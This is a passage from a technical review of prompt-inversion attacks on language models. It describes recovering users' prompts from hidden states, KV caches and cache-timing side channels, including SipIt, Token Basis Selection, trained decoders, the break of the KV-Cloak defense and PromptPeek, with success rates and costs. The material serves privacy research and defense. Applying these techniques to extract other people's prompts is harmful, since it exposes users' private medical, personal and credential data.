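| Mistral-7B | 1.748 | 2.692 | 1.136 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.368 | 20.956 | 8.780 | 9.020 |

With 8-bit weights, the distance more than doubles for all three models. With 4-bit weights, it more than doubles only for Phi-4-mini, unless one uses the main search's figure for Llama. The two full-precision columns should match but don't. One lists 1.274 for Llama and the other lists it for Mistral, so there may be a copying error. A larger distance doesn't necessarily make prompts easier to tell apart, because all the vectors may only have become longer.

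Quantizing the weights still leaves the hidden states at higher precision. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states instead. Rounding to 8 bits still produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in its deeper layers. The rounding used one scale for a whole layer, so a few very large values made the steps coarse for all the others. A better method would probably cause fewer collisions. Von Strauss also compared only last-position states, so two prompts that collide there may still have different rounded states at earlier positions.

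### Different states do not guarantee recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues titled their paper *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, but injectivity doesn't make a model invertible in practice. If every prompt produces a different internal state, each state corresponds to exactly one prompt, but finding that prompt could still take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, nobody can reconstruct a file from its SHA-256 hash (a short fingerprint that software uses to check files), even though no two files with the same hash have been found.

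There is also a limit to how much text one vector can identify. Nikolaou and colleagues don't calculate it, but the arithmetic, done here for a model the size of Llama-3-8B, is short. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries up to

log₂ 128,000 ≈ 16.97 bits

so the vector has room for 65,536 / 16.97, or roughly 3,860, arbitrary tokens. For longer prompts there are more possible texts than possible vectors, and some texts must share a last state. The medical prompt of 4,112 tokens that Dong and colleagues inverted was already past this length, although they had far more than the last state to work with. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a real number with unlimited digits can hold any amount of information.

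Almost all of those colliding prompts would be gibberish. Ordinary text is much more predictable than random tokens and takes fewer bits to encode, so two sensible prompts of 5,000 tokens may well have different states. But the states a model computes probably use only a small part of the available range, so some collisions could occur between shorter prompts.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) indicates roughly how much of this capacity a model can use. The experiments tuned input vectors until a language model could reproduce a long text from them. By the same arithmetic, a vector of 2,048 numbers has room for about 1,931 tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, which has vectors of that size, reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector, a little under a quarter of the limit. An ordinary hidden state would presumably store less, since it isn't tuned to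 store text.

The limit doesn't matter to an observer who has the state vectors at every position, because a longer prompt comes with more vectors. If the observer already knows the first nine tokens, the tenth vector only has to identify the tenth token out of 128,000 possibilities, which takes 17 bits, and the vector has 65,536 bits.

### Finding the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues explain their method, SipIt, with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c. Suppose the prompt is "ab" and the observer has both hidden states. The first state depends only on the first token, so the observer runs a, b and c through the model separately and finds that only a reproduces that state. The observer then runs "aa", "ab" and "ac" and finds that only "ab" reproduces the second state, so the observer has recovered the prompt.

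This takes at most six trials, three for each position, whereas trying every two-token prompt could take nine. In general, for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the search needs at most T × V trials instead of Vᵀ. For a real model with a vocabulary of 128,000, a 20-token prompt needs at most 2.56 million trials instead of about 10¹⁰².

The search requires each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a model with bidirectional attention, such as many encoders used for retrieval, the first token's state would also depend on later tokens that the observer has not yet found.

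Thomas and colleagues use the same search and describe it in detail in an earlier version of their paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). They also extend it to states scrambled to hide the text. The same model can give slightly different numbers for the same prompt on different machines, because computers round after every addition and the result depends on the order in which a graphics processor adds the numbers. An observer who required an exact match would therefore often find none.

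Thomas and colleagues therefore accept a token if the absolute differences between its state vector and the observed one add up to less than a threshold. If no token meets this test, they take the closest. They chose the threshold for each layer using 50 practice prompts, and an attacker with the weights could do the same. SipIt allows for small differences in a similar way.

### Choosing which tokens to try first

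Even T × V trials can be slow. When Nikolaou and colleagues tried tokens in random order on GPT-2 Small, recovering a 20-token prompt took 3,890 seconds on average. SipIt's usual ordering reduced this to 28 seconds.

SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to test. It runs the model with an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token's input embedding, then calculates a small change to the vector that would bring the resulting hidden state closer to the observed one. After making that change, it tests the token nearest the vector that it hasn't yet ruled out. If that token fails, it adjusts the vector again. In tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt found the right token after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary, which is roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

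Thomas and colleagues instead test the most likely tokens first. A language model, which they call the proposal model, ranks the whole vocabulary by probability given the text recovered so far. After "Anna has lupus and", it might rank "takes" near the top and "carburettor" near the bottom. Their proposal model was the same model that had produced the hidden states, so the attacker needed nothing extra. Testing tokens in this order reduced the average number of trials to about 100 per token, even though Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

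The two orderings are probably slow on different kinds of text. A proposal model works best on predictable writing, and a random password or an unusual surname could be thousands of places down its list. Gradients don't depend on how likely the text is. Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on GPT-2 with 50 prompts of 100 tokens from each of three sources. Recovery took an average of 107 seconds for random tokens, 129 for Wikipedia text, and 146 for text from the collection used to train GPT-2. The times varied widely within each group, but random text was at least no slower to recover. Random-looking secrets such as access keys would therefore get no protection from being hard to guess.

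The proposal model seems to be faster than SipIt on larger models. Thomas and colleagues typically needed about two minutes for 50 tokens, or about 2.4 seconds per token. SipIt took 549 seconds for 10 tokens on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 55 seconds per token. The comparison is rough because the programs and test conditions differed.

### How often exact recovery succeeds

| Test | Model | Prompts | Recovered exactly |
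|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-IT, six layers | 1,000, up to 50 tokens | 100% at every layer |
| Thomas and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six layers | 1,000, up to 50 tokens | 99.7% to 100% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 100, 20 tokens | 100% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 | 150, 100 tokens | 100% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50, 10 tokens | 100% |
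| Słowikowski and Majewski, running SipIt's code | GPT-2 small | 100, 10 tokens | 100% |

Thomas and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they tested the most prompts and used larger models than GPT-2. Their prompts came from web pages collected after the models' training data ended, so the proposal model could not have memorized them. They took hidden states from layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26 and found that depth made almost no difference to recovery. Recovery failed only in Llama, for one prompt in 1,000 at layer 21 and three in 1,000 at layer 26.

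Most of these failures involved unexpected line breaks or hyphens, and others involved accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". The proposal model ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token's state was just close enough to pass the threshold, so the search accepted it without trying the right one. Testing the whole vocabulary and taking the closest match would avoid such mistakes but take much longer. Nikolaou and colleagues write that the method of Thomas and colleagues always has to score every token before choosing. The algorithm in the earlier version of the paper can stop before it has scored them all, which causes these errors.

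Prompts in everyday use are often much longer than 50 tokens. Thomas and colleagues tried a small number with more than 200 tokens and recovered nearly all of them perfectly. If the worst error rate in their main test, three in 1,000 per 50 tokens, held at any length, they would recover a 4,000-token prompt perfectly about 79% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested this search at such lengths, and one early mistake could spoil the text after it.

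An attacker who has the weights can tell when a recovered token is wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski, using a slower method of their own, ran the recovered tokens back through GPT-2 and summed the squared differences between the resulting states and the observed ones. For perfect recoveries, the total stayed around 10⁻¹¹. When a token was wrong, the total jumped at that position and kept rising, because every later state also depends on that token. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the totals for failed and perfect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. The attacker can therefore locate the error without seeing the original text and search that position more thoroughly.

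Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their results that data-protection law should treat stored hidden states like prompts. The comparison is technically fair when someone holds both the full set of states and the model's weights.

### How much error the search can tolerate

Observed states may differ from the ones the attacker computes, because of rounding, different hardware or deliberate noise. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the prompt if the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between candidate tokens. If π is the text recovered so far and h_t(π ⊕ v) is the hidden state at position t after adding token v, the smallest gap is

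Δ = min ‖h_t(π ⊕ v) − h_t(π ⊕ v′)‖ over all pairs of different tokens v and v′

and the error e_t must satisfy

‖e_t‖ < Δ/2

For example, suppose the two tokens in the vocabulary whose states are closest together after "Anna has" are "lupus" and "asthma", and their states are 0.6 apart. If the true token is "lupus" and the error is 0.2, the observed state is 0.2 from the "lupus" state and at least 0.4 from the "asthma" state. A threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 accepts "lupus" and rejects "asthma". If the error were 0.35, the observed state could be closer to "asthma".

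The gap varies by text and layer. Nikolaou and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 Small by adding 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The average smallest gap rose from 1.9 in the first layer to 4.6 in the last. The full vocabulary has about 50 times as many tokens as they tested, so the true smallest gaps must be the same or smaller.

Von Strauss derives the same limit of half the gap for rounding, and shows that recovery can't be guaranteed for any larger error, since two states could then both end up at the midpoint between them. This is the worst case, however. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random error rarely points straight at the nearest wrong candidate, and many tokens have no close neighbour. An attacker may therefore still recover the prompt when the error is larger than Δ/2.

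Nikolaou and colleagues present their test on 4-bit models as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise. But their description suggests that the search ran on the same 4-bit model that had produced the states. If so, the rounding affected the observed states and the attacker's trials equally and would have mostly cancelled out. The test shows that someone who has a 4-bit model can recover prompts from it, but not what would happen if a company had privately fine-tuned an open model and the attacker had only the public version.

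Thomas and colleagues make the same requirement their first assumption. The attacker's computation must match the one that produced the states, apart from small numerical differences. To test candidates, the attacker needs only the model's layers up to the one where the states were taken.

### When only the last state is available

The search stops working if the observer has only the state at the last position. In the three-letter example, the observer would have the second state of "ab" but not the first. The observer couldn't confirm "a" before moving on to "b", and so might have to try all nine prompts. For real prompts, the number of possibilities quickly becomes too large to search.

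*Rep2Text* (2025) studies how much of the input the last state retains, and tries to recover information from that state without any hints about the text. But as of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an efficient method that recovers the exact prompt from the last state alone.

An observer who already knows most of the prompt can still learn a lot from the last state. Suppose a clinic's software always sends "Anna has ___ and takes ___", with the diagnosis and the drug filled in. An observer with the weights and a list of 1,000 diagnoses and 1,000 drugs would have to test at most a million combinations, fewer than the 2.56 million trials that a full search for 20 tokens could require. An observer who already suspected lupus and a particular drug could check with a single run of the model.

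## Approximate recovery by optimization and by trained decoders

Token-by-token search recovers prompts almost perfectly, but it needs the model's exact weights and has to find the tokens in order. Optimization also uses the weights but can work on every position of a prompt at once. A trained decoder doesn't need the weights if the attacker has enough examples of texts and the hidden states they produce. Both methods make more mistakes than the search.

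### Adjusting the input until the states match

An attacker can't move gradually from "asthma" to "lupus", because there are no tokens in between. But a model can also process vectors that don't correspond to any token. The attacker can therefore adjust vectors as SipIt does, but at every position at once, following the gradient until the resulting states are close to the observed ones. This takes thousands of small changes, and only then does the attacker replace each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar to it.

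Suppose embeddings have two numbers, with "lupus" at (1, 2) and "asthma" at (2, 1), and the model's only layer doubles the first number. The observed state for "lupus" is then (2, 2). The attacker starts from the vector (0, 0), whose state is at a squared distance of 8 from the observed state. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 moves the vector to (0.8, 0.4) and cuts the squared distance to 2.72. After ten steps the vector is at about (1.00, 1.79), which points in nearly the same direction as "lupus", so the attacker chooses that token.

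Dong and colleagues call this method Embedding Recovery. It minimizes the loss

L = d(ψ_l(ŵ), h_l) + λ · L_dm

where ŵ contains the adjustable vectors, ψ_l is the model's first l layers, h_l contains the observed states, and d is a distance such as the mean squared error. The second term deals with a side effect. Vectors that fit the states well can grow longer than real embeddings, which leads to wrong tokens at the end. L_dm measures how much the adjustable vectors differ as a group from real embeddings, and λ sets how much this counts. In most of the tests λ was zero.

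An older approach gives each position one adjustable weight for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model the weighted mixture. For Llama-3, this requires optimizing 128,000 numbers per position instead of 4,096. When Dong and colleagues tried it on states from the second layer of Llama-2, the recovered texts shared no tokens with the originals.

### Why depth causes trouble

The attacker computes the gradient by working backwards from the observed layer to the input. Each layer multiplies the result, so the gradient can become enormous over many layers. If the layer in the example multiplied the first number by 30 instead of 2, the first step would move that number from 0 to 180, when the right answer is 1. Practical optimizers limit the size of each step, but a gradient this steep is still a poor indication of where the answer lies. Dong and colleagues measured gradients of around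 10¹² for Embedding Recovery at layer 8 of Llama-2.

Their method for deep layers, Token Basis Selection, adjusts the vectors indirectly:

ŵ = α · arctan(zB)

The rows of B are perpendicular directions, z sets how much of each direction to use, and α is 5/π. The attacker adjusts z instead of ŵ. The arctangent keeps every number in ŵ between −2.5 and 2.5 and shrinks the gradient as a number nears those limits. At layer 8, the gradients stayed about as small as at layer 2.

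Dong and colleagues partly credit the new directions, but the arctangent probably matters more. Changing to a set of perpendicular directions only rotates the space, which doesn't change a gradient's length.

### Results by layer and length

They tested both methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens.

| Method | Layer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
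| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

At layer 8, Embedding Recovery still found most tokens but rarely recovered a whole prompt, because its output included stray tokens. For instance, it recovered the date "2/2/2017" as "två017". At layer 16 it mostly failed, with a token F1 of 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts. Token Basis Selection did worse at layer 16 than at layer 24, often returning Russian or Korean tokens in place of English ones, and Dong and colleagues could not explain why.

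The low scores in deep layers must come from a failure of the optimization rather than a loss of information about the prompt, because token-by-token search recovers more than 99% of prompts from layer 26 of a similar model.

The test on longer prompts used the 25 longest from each of four collections, with states from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the best settings, Token Basis Selection reached a token F1 of 97.9 on mental-health questions, 96.7 on other medical questions, and 92.1 and 94.5 on two sets of programming problems. The recovered text of the 4,112-token medical prompt scored 86.88, with roughly 540 tokens wrong or missing, but a reader could follow the rest. Many errors were near-synonyms. In a 384-token message about a family dispute, the first wrong token was "boyfriend"; the correct token, "friend", was the third-closest candidate.

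These results depend on carefully chosen settings. In one comparison, making the steps five times larger cut the score on mental-health questions from 90.6 to 78.5. An attacker who has the weights can find good settings by practising on other prompts.

The results also depend on the model. The method recovered none of the long prompts exactly from Llama-3, but it recovered 64% of the 50 longest prompts in one programming collection and 50% in the other from Qwen2.5-Coder. The rate on the first collection was 12.9% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5. Dong and colleagues suspect that Qwen models are easier to invert because they add learned constants to their queries, keys and values. They did not test this, and it wouldn't explain the gap between the two Qwen models, since both add these constants.

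Someone who has the weights may not need optimization. Thomas and colleagues reported that their search took 2.4 seconds per token. At that rate, 4,112 tokens would take just under three hours, or somewhat longer because each trial slows down as the text grows.

### Optimizing one position at a time

Słowikowski and Majewski combined the two approaches on the last layer of GPT-2 small. They worked through the input one position at a time. At each position, they optimized a vector, then ran the tokens closest to it through the model in turn until one reproduced the observed state.

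This method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 optimization steps and the 2,000 closest tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and the 10,000 closest tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates. But in a separate test, doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84%, so the extra steps may account for at least half of the gain. Considering 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, also makes the method more like an exhaustive search. On the same 100 prompts, this method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token, while Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token.

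Most of the errors were on function words and punctuation. Of the 542 wrong tokens in the first configuration, 417 began with a space, as most English words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. These are counts rather than error rates, and common words would produce many errors even if they were no harder to recover than others. Their embeddings are crowded, though, which is a plausible reason for them to be harder to recover.

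### Translating states into text

An attacker who lacks the weights can still train a decoder by submitting texts and recording the states the model returns, as GEIA does for sentence embeddings.

Dong and colleagues treated the states as a foreign language. They used T5, a model with an encoder and a decoder that researchers often use for translation, and added a small network in front to convert the states into vectors of the size T5 accepts. They trained it on a large collection of instructions and the states these produced in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested it on new prompts:

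| Test prompts | Average length | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as the training text | 26 tokens | 61.38% | 96.9 |
| General requests from another collection | 89 tokens | 13.0% | 65.8 |
| Synthetic instructions for custom chatbots | 177 tokens | 0% | 72.9 |

On short, familiar prompts, the decoder did better than Token Basis Selection did with access to the weights, although the two were tested on different models. The decoder's advantage disappeared on other text. Prompt length can't be the only reason, because token F1 was higher on the 177-token prompts than on the 89-token ones.

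The effect of unfamiliar text was clearest on code. Dong and colleagues trained the decoder for Llama-3.3-70B on about 9,500 general requests. The decoder reached a token F1 of 90.8 on long mental-health questions but only 60.4 on programming problems. In one failure, it reproduced the request for a database query in readable English but replaced much of the table that followed with placeholders for unknown tokens, so part of the problem may be T5's vocabulary. A decoder trained on code would presumably do better.

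Decoders and optimization also fail in different ways. Optimization leaves obviously wrong tokens, such as a Korean token in an English sentence, so the attacker can see roughly where the errors are. The decoder's output is fluent but can leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a prompt, and nothing in the output shows the omission.

A decoder can also work from one hidden state, although the goal is then to recover the prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes such a decoder for a state of 2,048 numbers, which the attacker must first estimate from a device's physical signals. A small network expands the state into 48 vectors, and a text model turns them into a prompt. The attacker trains both on prompts run through a public copy of the model, without using the victim's device.

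### When strangers run part of the model

In collaborative inference systems such as Petals, participants routinely receive the hidden states of other people's prompts. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) presents another optimization attack for participants who know the weights. The attack keeps the adjustable vectors close to real embeddings, then chooses tokens using both the activations and the likely meaning of the text. Fan and Wang report that a much simpler attack can match the best earlier results.

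Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, studied participants who don't know the weights of the layers before their own. They compared the states for "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with those for the same sentence about a cat. The states differed greatly at the fourth position but only slightly at later ones, although every later state depends on the animal too. They describe the state at position i as

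e_i = g(t_i) + ε(t_1, …, t_{i−1})

where g(t_i) is a large part that depends on the token at that position, and ε is a small shift caused by the earlier tokens. If so, the attacker doesn't need a decoder that writes sentences. A classifier can take one state at a time and name its token, and an error at one position doesn't affect the next.

When the training and target texts came from the same source, the classifier identified more than 90% of tokens at every layer tested, in models including Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5. A prompt recovered at that accuracy is readable but seldom perfect. If errors were independent, a classifier with 90% accuracy per token would recover a 50-token prompt perfectly about once in 200 attempts.

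Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar text. At layer 32 of GPT-2, it was 98% on Wikipedia passages but 61% on questions from another source, because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never appeared in training. Luo and colleagues fixed most of this by submitting 256 random sequences ending in each missing token. The improved classifier then recovered 81% to 98% of tokens in prompts with personal details, depending on the model and layer. From the last layer of Llama-3.2, it recovered the name Olena Henricksen and the date 7 November 1960, with a few stray letters elsewhere in the prompts. An adapted version of vec2text gave the date as 1 January 2020.

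This suggests that the poor results on code arise partly because the decoders rely on familiar sentences, although Luo and colleagues did not test code. Their fix takes many queries. For Phi-3.5 it used about 73 million tokens, which would have cost $91 at the late-2024 price of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. An attacker who could submit each vocabulary token only once still identified 92% of the tokens in Wikipedia text after the first layer, but only 40% near the middle of the model and 14% at the end.

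Participants can also share the work of training a model, in which case the activations come from the training text. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, considered a group fine-tuning a public model on private data. The attacker runs one stage of the model and secretly keeps the activations it receives. The attacker trains a decoder on activations produced by running Wikipedia text through the original public model. Fine-tuning changes the early layers so little that this decoder also works on the model being fine-tuned.

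Dai and colleagues tested it on invented personal records, with the attacker at the third of six stages. They counted an item as recovered if all its letters and digits were right:

| Item | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Social security number | 76% | 57% | 38% |
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The decoder needed the same design as the victim's model. Decoders based on Mistral or Qwen2.5 learned the Wikipedia examples well but mostly failed on the private text.

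### Recovering prompts from the output

Some attackers see only the model's outputs. logit2text trains a decoder on the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, and output2prompt trains one on the text of the answer. On the 479 short prompts, Dong and colleagues measured exact-match rates of 25.4% for logit2text and 16.2% for output2prompt, with token F1 scores of 75.2 and 75.9. Embedding Recovery at layer 2 scored much higher. Token Basis Selection scored about the same as logit2text at layer 24 and well below both output-based methods at layer 32.

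Dong and colleagues attribute the lower exact-match rates of the output methods partly to information lost in the output. That can't explain the result at layer 32, because the model calculates the next-token probabilities from the last layer's state, so they can't contain anything about the prompt that the state lacks. The more likely reason is that both output decoders had been trained on prompts from the same collection, while Token Basis Selection used no information about what people usually write.

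The output methods do much worse with less training data. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained them on 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections, whereas earlier work had used millions. Exact match averaged 0.05% for logit2text and 3.99% for output2prompt. Their own method reached 10.43%, with a token F1 of 65.9. It trains a small encoder to turn the answer into vectors from which the original model can generate the prompt, so it needs that model's weights. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) also uses the weights, but optimizes mixtures of tokens until the model gives the observed output.

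An answer can also lack the information needed to recover the prompt. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". The hidden states for the two prompts would still differ. In Luo and colleagues' test on prompts with personal details, output2prompt recovered 21% to 41% of tokens from answers, roughly half or less of what the classifier recovered from hidden states.

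### What secret weights protect

Keeping a model's weights secret does not necessarily prevent inversion. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) states that inversion attacks require the weights of the layers before the observed states, but its own experiment trains a small decoder from about 1,100 pairs of states and tokens, and this training doesn't require those weights.

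Keeping the model secret does take away the attacker's gradients and the ability to test guesses privately. How much this matters depends partly on whether the secret model is a modified version of a public one. Dong and colleagues showed that an attacker can determine this from the model's states. They trained a network to compress and restore the states of one public model, and found that it restored the states of that model's descendants accurately but those of unrelated models poorly. By training a separate network for each of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, they could identify a modified model's parent almost perfectly.

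Knowing the parent model helps optimization little, so even modest private fine-tuning gives real protection against Token Basis Selection. Dong and colleagues ran this attack using Llama-3 as a stand-in for a version fine-tuned on medical text. Token F1 on mental-health questions was at most 32.1, and it rose to 43.4 after they trained the stand-in to imitate the target's states. With Llama-3.1 as the target, the best scores were 27.5 and 30.8. On programming problems, the scores ranged from 15.6 to 29.6. With the target's own weights, the same method had scored above 90 on these kinds of text.

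It gives much less protection against trained decoders. A decoder trained on the states of Llama-3.1 and applied unchanged to those of Llama-3 scored 78.6 on mental-health questions but only 40.6 on programming problems. Dai and colleagues' attack relies on the same tolerance for differences between models.

Keeping the weights secret protects even less against an attacker who can submit text and see the resulting states, as a customer or partner might. The attacker could search token by token, using the provider's own system to compute the states of candidate texts and comparing them with the observed ones. At the roughly 100 trials per token that Thomas and colleagues needed, a 50-token prompt would take about 5,000 queries, far fewer than it takes to train a good classifier. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an attacker without the weights would need another model to rank the candidates.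 Still, limiting queries would probably protect against this attack better than keeping the weights secret.

Keeping the weights secret protects best against a thief who copies stored states from a model unrelated to any public one, has no matching texts, and cannot query the model. Even then, if the weights later leak or the company publishes them, anyone who kept a full set of states can recover the prompts exactly.

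## Recovering information from caches and retained memory states

Most hidden states are discarded once the next layer has used them, but a model needs the keys and values of past tokens for as long as a conversation lasts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, put their size at roughly 1 MB per token, so a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 10 GB. Keeping them between requests saves money. At OpenAI's usual rates, sending the same long instructions ten times and reusing the cache costs 2.15 times as much as processing them once, instead of ten times as much.

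Hybrid models save memory by using a recurrent state in some of their layers. Qwen3.5-2B has 18 such layers and six with an ordinary KV cache. Its recurrent state contains about 4.7 million numbers, however long the conversation gets. For each token, every part S of the state changes to

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

where k and v are the token's key and value, α sets how much of the old content to keep, and β sets how strongly to write the new content.

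Suppose S has only two numbers, with α = 1 and β = 1/2. A token with key (1, 0) and value 4 changes an empty state to (2, 0). The next token, with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 2, changes it to (2.24, 0.32). Both numbers now depend on both tokens, whereas a KV cache would hold each token's key and value separately.

### Reading a prompt from a KV cache

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, studied a provider that runs a model inside secure hardware but keeps the KV cache outside it, because the cache is so large. They showed that someone with the model's weights can recover the prompt from the cache of any single layer.

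One simple attack on a key-value cache reverses the multiplication that produced the keys or values. In the first layer this gives the input embeddings, which identify the tokens. In deeper layers it gives only hidden states, which the attacker would still have to turn back into tokens. The attack worked perfectly on LLaMA-7B but failed on most newer models, whose keys and values are shorter than the vectors they come from.

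The stronger attack is the token-by-token search from earlier sections, applied to keys and values. The attacker tests likely tokens in batches of 256 and accepts one if its distance from the observed entry is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. A wrong token passes this test about 0.135% of the time. If the right token is 64th in line, the chance that none of the 63 before it passes is

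0.99865⁶³ ≈ 0.918

At that rate, a 50-token prompt would be recovered without error only about 1.4% of the time. Most tokens are much earlier in the list of candidates, though, and an attacker who first runs known prompts through the model can avoid most of these errors by calibrating the threshold.

Luo, Shao and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 real chatbot conversations and scored how similar the recovered text was in meaning, with 1 as a perfect score:

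| Target model | Attacker's weights | Threshold | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same | Simple | 0.873 | 0.652 | 0.764 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same | Calibrated | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | The original model's | Simple | 0.642 | 0.492 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | The original model's | Calibrated | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
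| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B's | Calibrated | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

The paper describes the attack on the fine-tuned model as highly effective, but this is true mainly of the first layer. The paper attributes the attack's failure on LLaMA-2 to a difference in architecture. But LLaMA and LLaMA-2 have nearly the same architecture at this size, so the attack more likely failed because Meta trained their weights separately.

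An attacker with the cache from every layer can also load it into the model, add the instruction "Repeat the previous content." and have the model generate a response. This method needs no search, but the output's average similarity to the original text was only 0.58.

### KV-Cloak and how it failed

To prevent these attacks, Luo, Shao and colleagues designed KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. If K contains a block's keys, one row per token, the service stores

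K′ = SP(K + A)M

M mixes the columns and S mixes the rows, and both stay secret. P shuffles the rows into a new random order for every block. The model can use shuffled rows because each key already contains its token's position. A adds very large numbers as a marker that lets the service work out how to undo the scrambling. Sixteen rows have about 21 trillion possible orders, which seemed far too many to try.

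With KV-Cloak on, all three attacks did no better than random text, and the model's scores on a standard knowledge test did not change. KV-Cloak added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with 3,021 for ordinary AES encryption, though the AES figure comes from a simple, unoptimized program. OpenAI's documentation describes storing encrypted keys and values, so encryption is evidently fast enough for some services.

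In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke KV-Cloak by submitting one token over and over. In the first layer, every row of values in a block is then the same, so shuffling changes only where the marker is. In the released code the marker occupies a single row, which leaves 16 possible results instead of 21 trillion. If the marker is in row j, the stored block is

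C_j = uwᵀ + s_j aᵀ

where uwᵀ comes from the repeated token, a is the marker and s_j is a column of S. Subtracting one block from another removes the repeated token:

C_i − C_j = (s_i − s_j)aᵀ

Only secret values remain, and the attacker can calculate the marker, the columns of S and finally M from all 16 results and the known token. Each block shows one of the 16 results at random, so seeing them all takes about 54 blocks on average, or roughly 870 tokens. Luo, Shao and colleagues had realized that repeated tokens would defeat the shuffling and added A partly for that reason, but A turned out to reveal the secrets.

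The attacker can then unscramble other users' blocks and look up each row in a table of first-layer values, which depend only on the token. Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, but not the order of the tokens. A language model then put the tokens in order for 602 of the prompts, and the reordered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 to the originals. In another test, which used invented passwords, card numbers and similar secrets, the attack identified the right secret among 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

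KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. The attack works only if the service uses the same secrets for the attacker's blocks and the victim's, so changing the row secrets regularly stops the attacker from reusing what they learned. Yi and colleagues recommend replacing the scrambling with encryption.

### Learning a prompt from the order of replies

PromptPeek, an attack by Wu and colleagues, exploits servers that share one KV cache among all their users, and it requires no access to activations. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, serves waiting requests starting with those that have the most opening text already in the cache.

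Suppose a user has sent "Anna has lupus" and the attacker has already worked out "Anna has". The attacker uses their own language model to suggest next tokens, then submits "Anna has asthma", "Anna has lupus" and so on between two groups of identical dummy requests, "Anna has %". The first dummies to run add "Anna has %" to the cache, so the remaining dummies match three cached tokens. "Anna has lupus" also matches three, so it keeps its place between the two groups. The wrong guesses match only two and run last. The guess whose reply arrives between those of the two dummy groups therefore contains the correct next token.

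Wu and colleagues fully recovered 899 of 1,000 ordinary instructions and 120 of 153 prompts that gave the model a role to play, but only 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, many of which had odd formatting. Their overall success rate of 95% also counts partial recoveries. A whole prompt took 1,500 to 4,800 guesses on average, not counting the dummies, and some tokens were much harder than others. The "Frank" in "Frankish Kingdom" took 4,093 guesses without background information and 24 with some. An attacker who knew the template of a fitness prompt needed only 60 requests to learn the user's sex, age, weight and height.

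Wu and colleagues ran these tests on their own server. On a public service, a guess might reach a different machine from the one that holds the victim's cache. Many servers also match cached text only in whole blocks of tokens, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes, and Luo, Shao and colleagues argue that guessing 16 tokens at once is infeasible. That is true of arbitrary text, but an attacker who knows everything in the block except the diagnosis might succeed with a list of 1,000 diagnoses.

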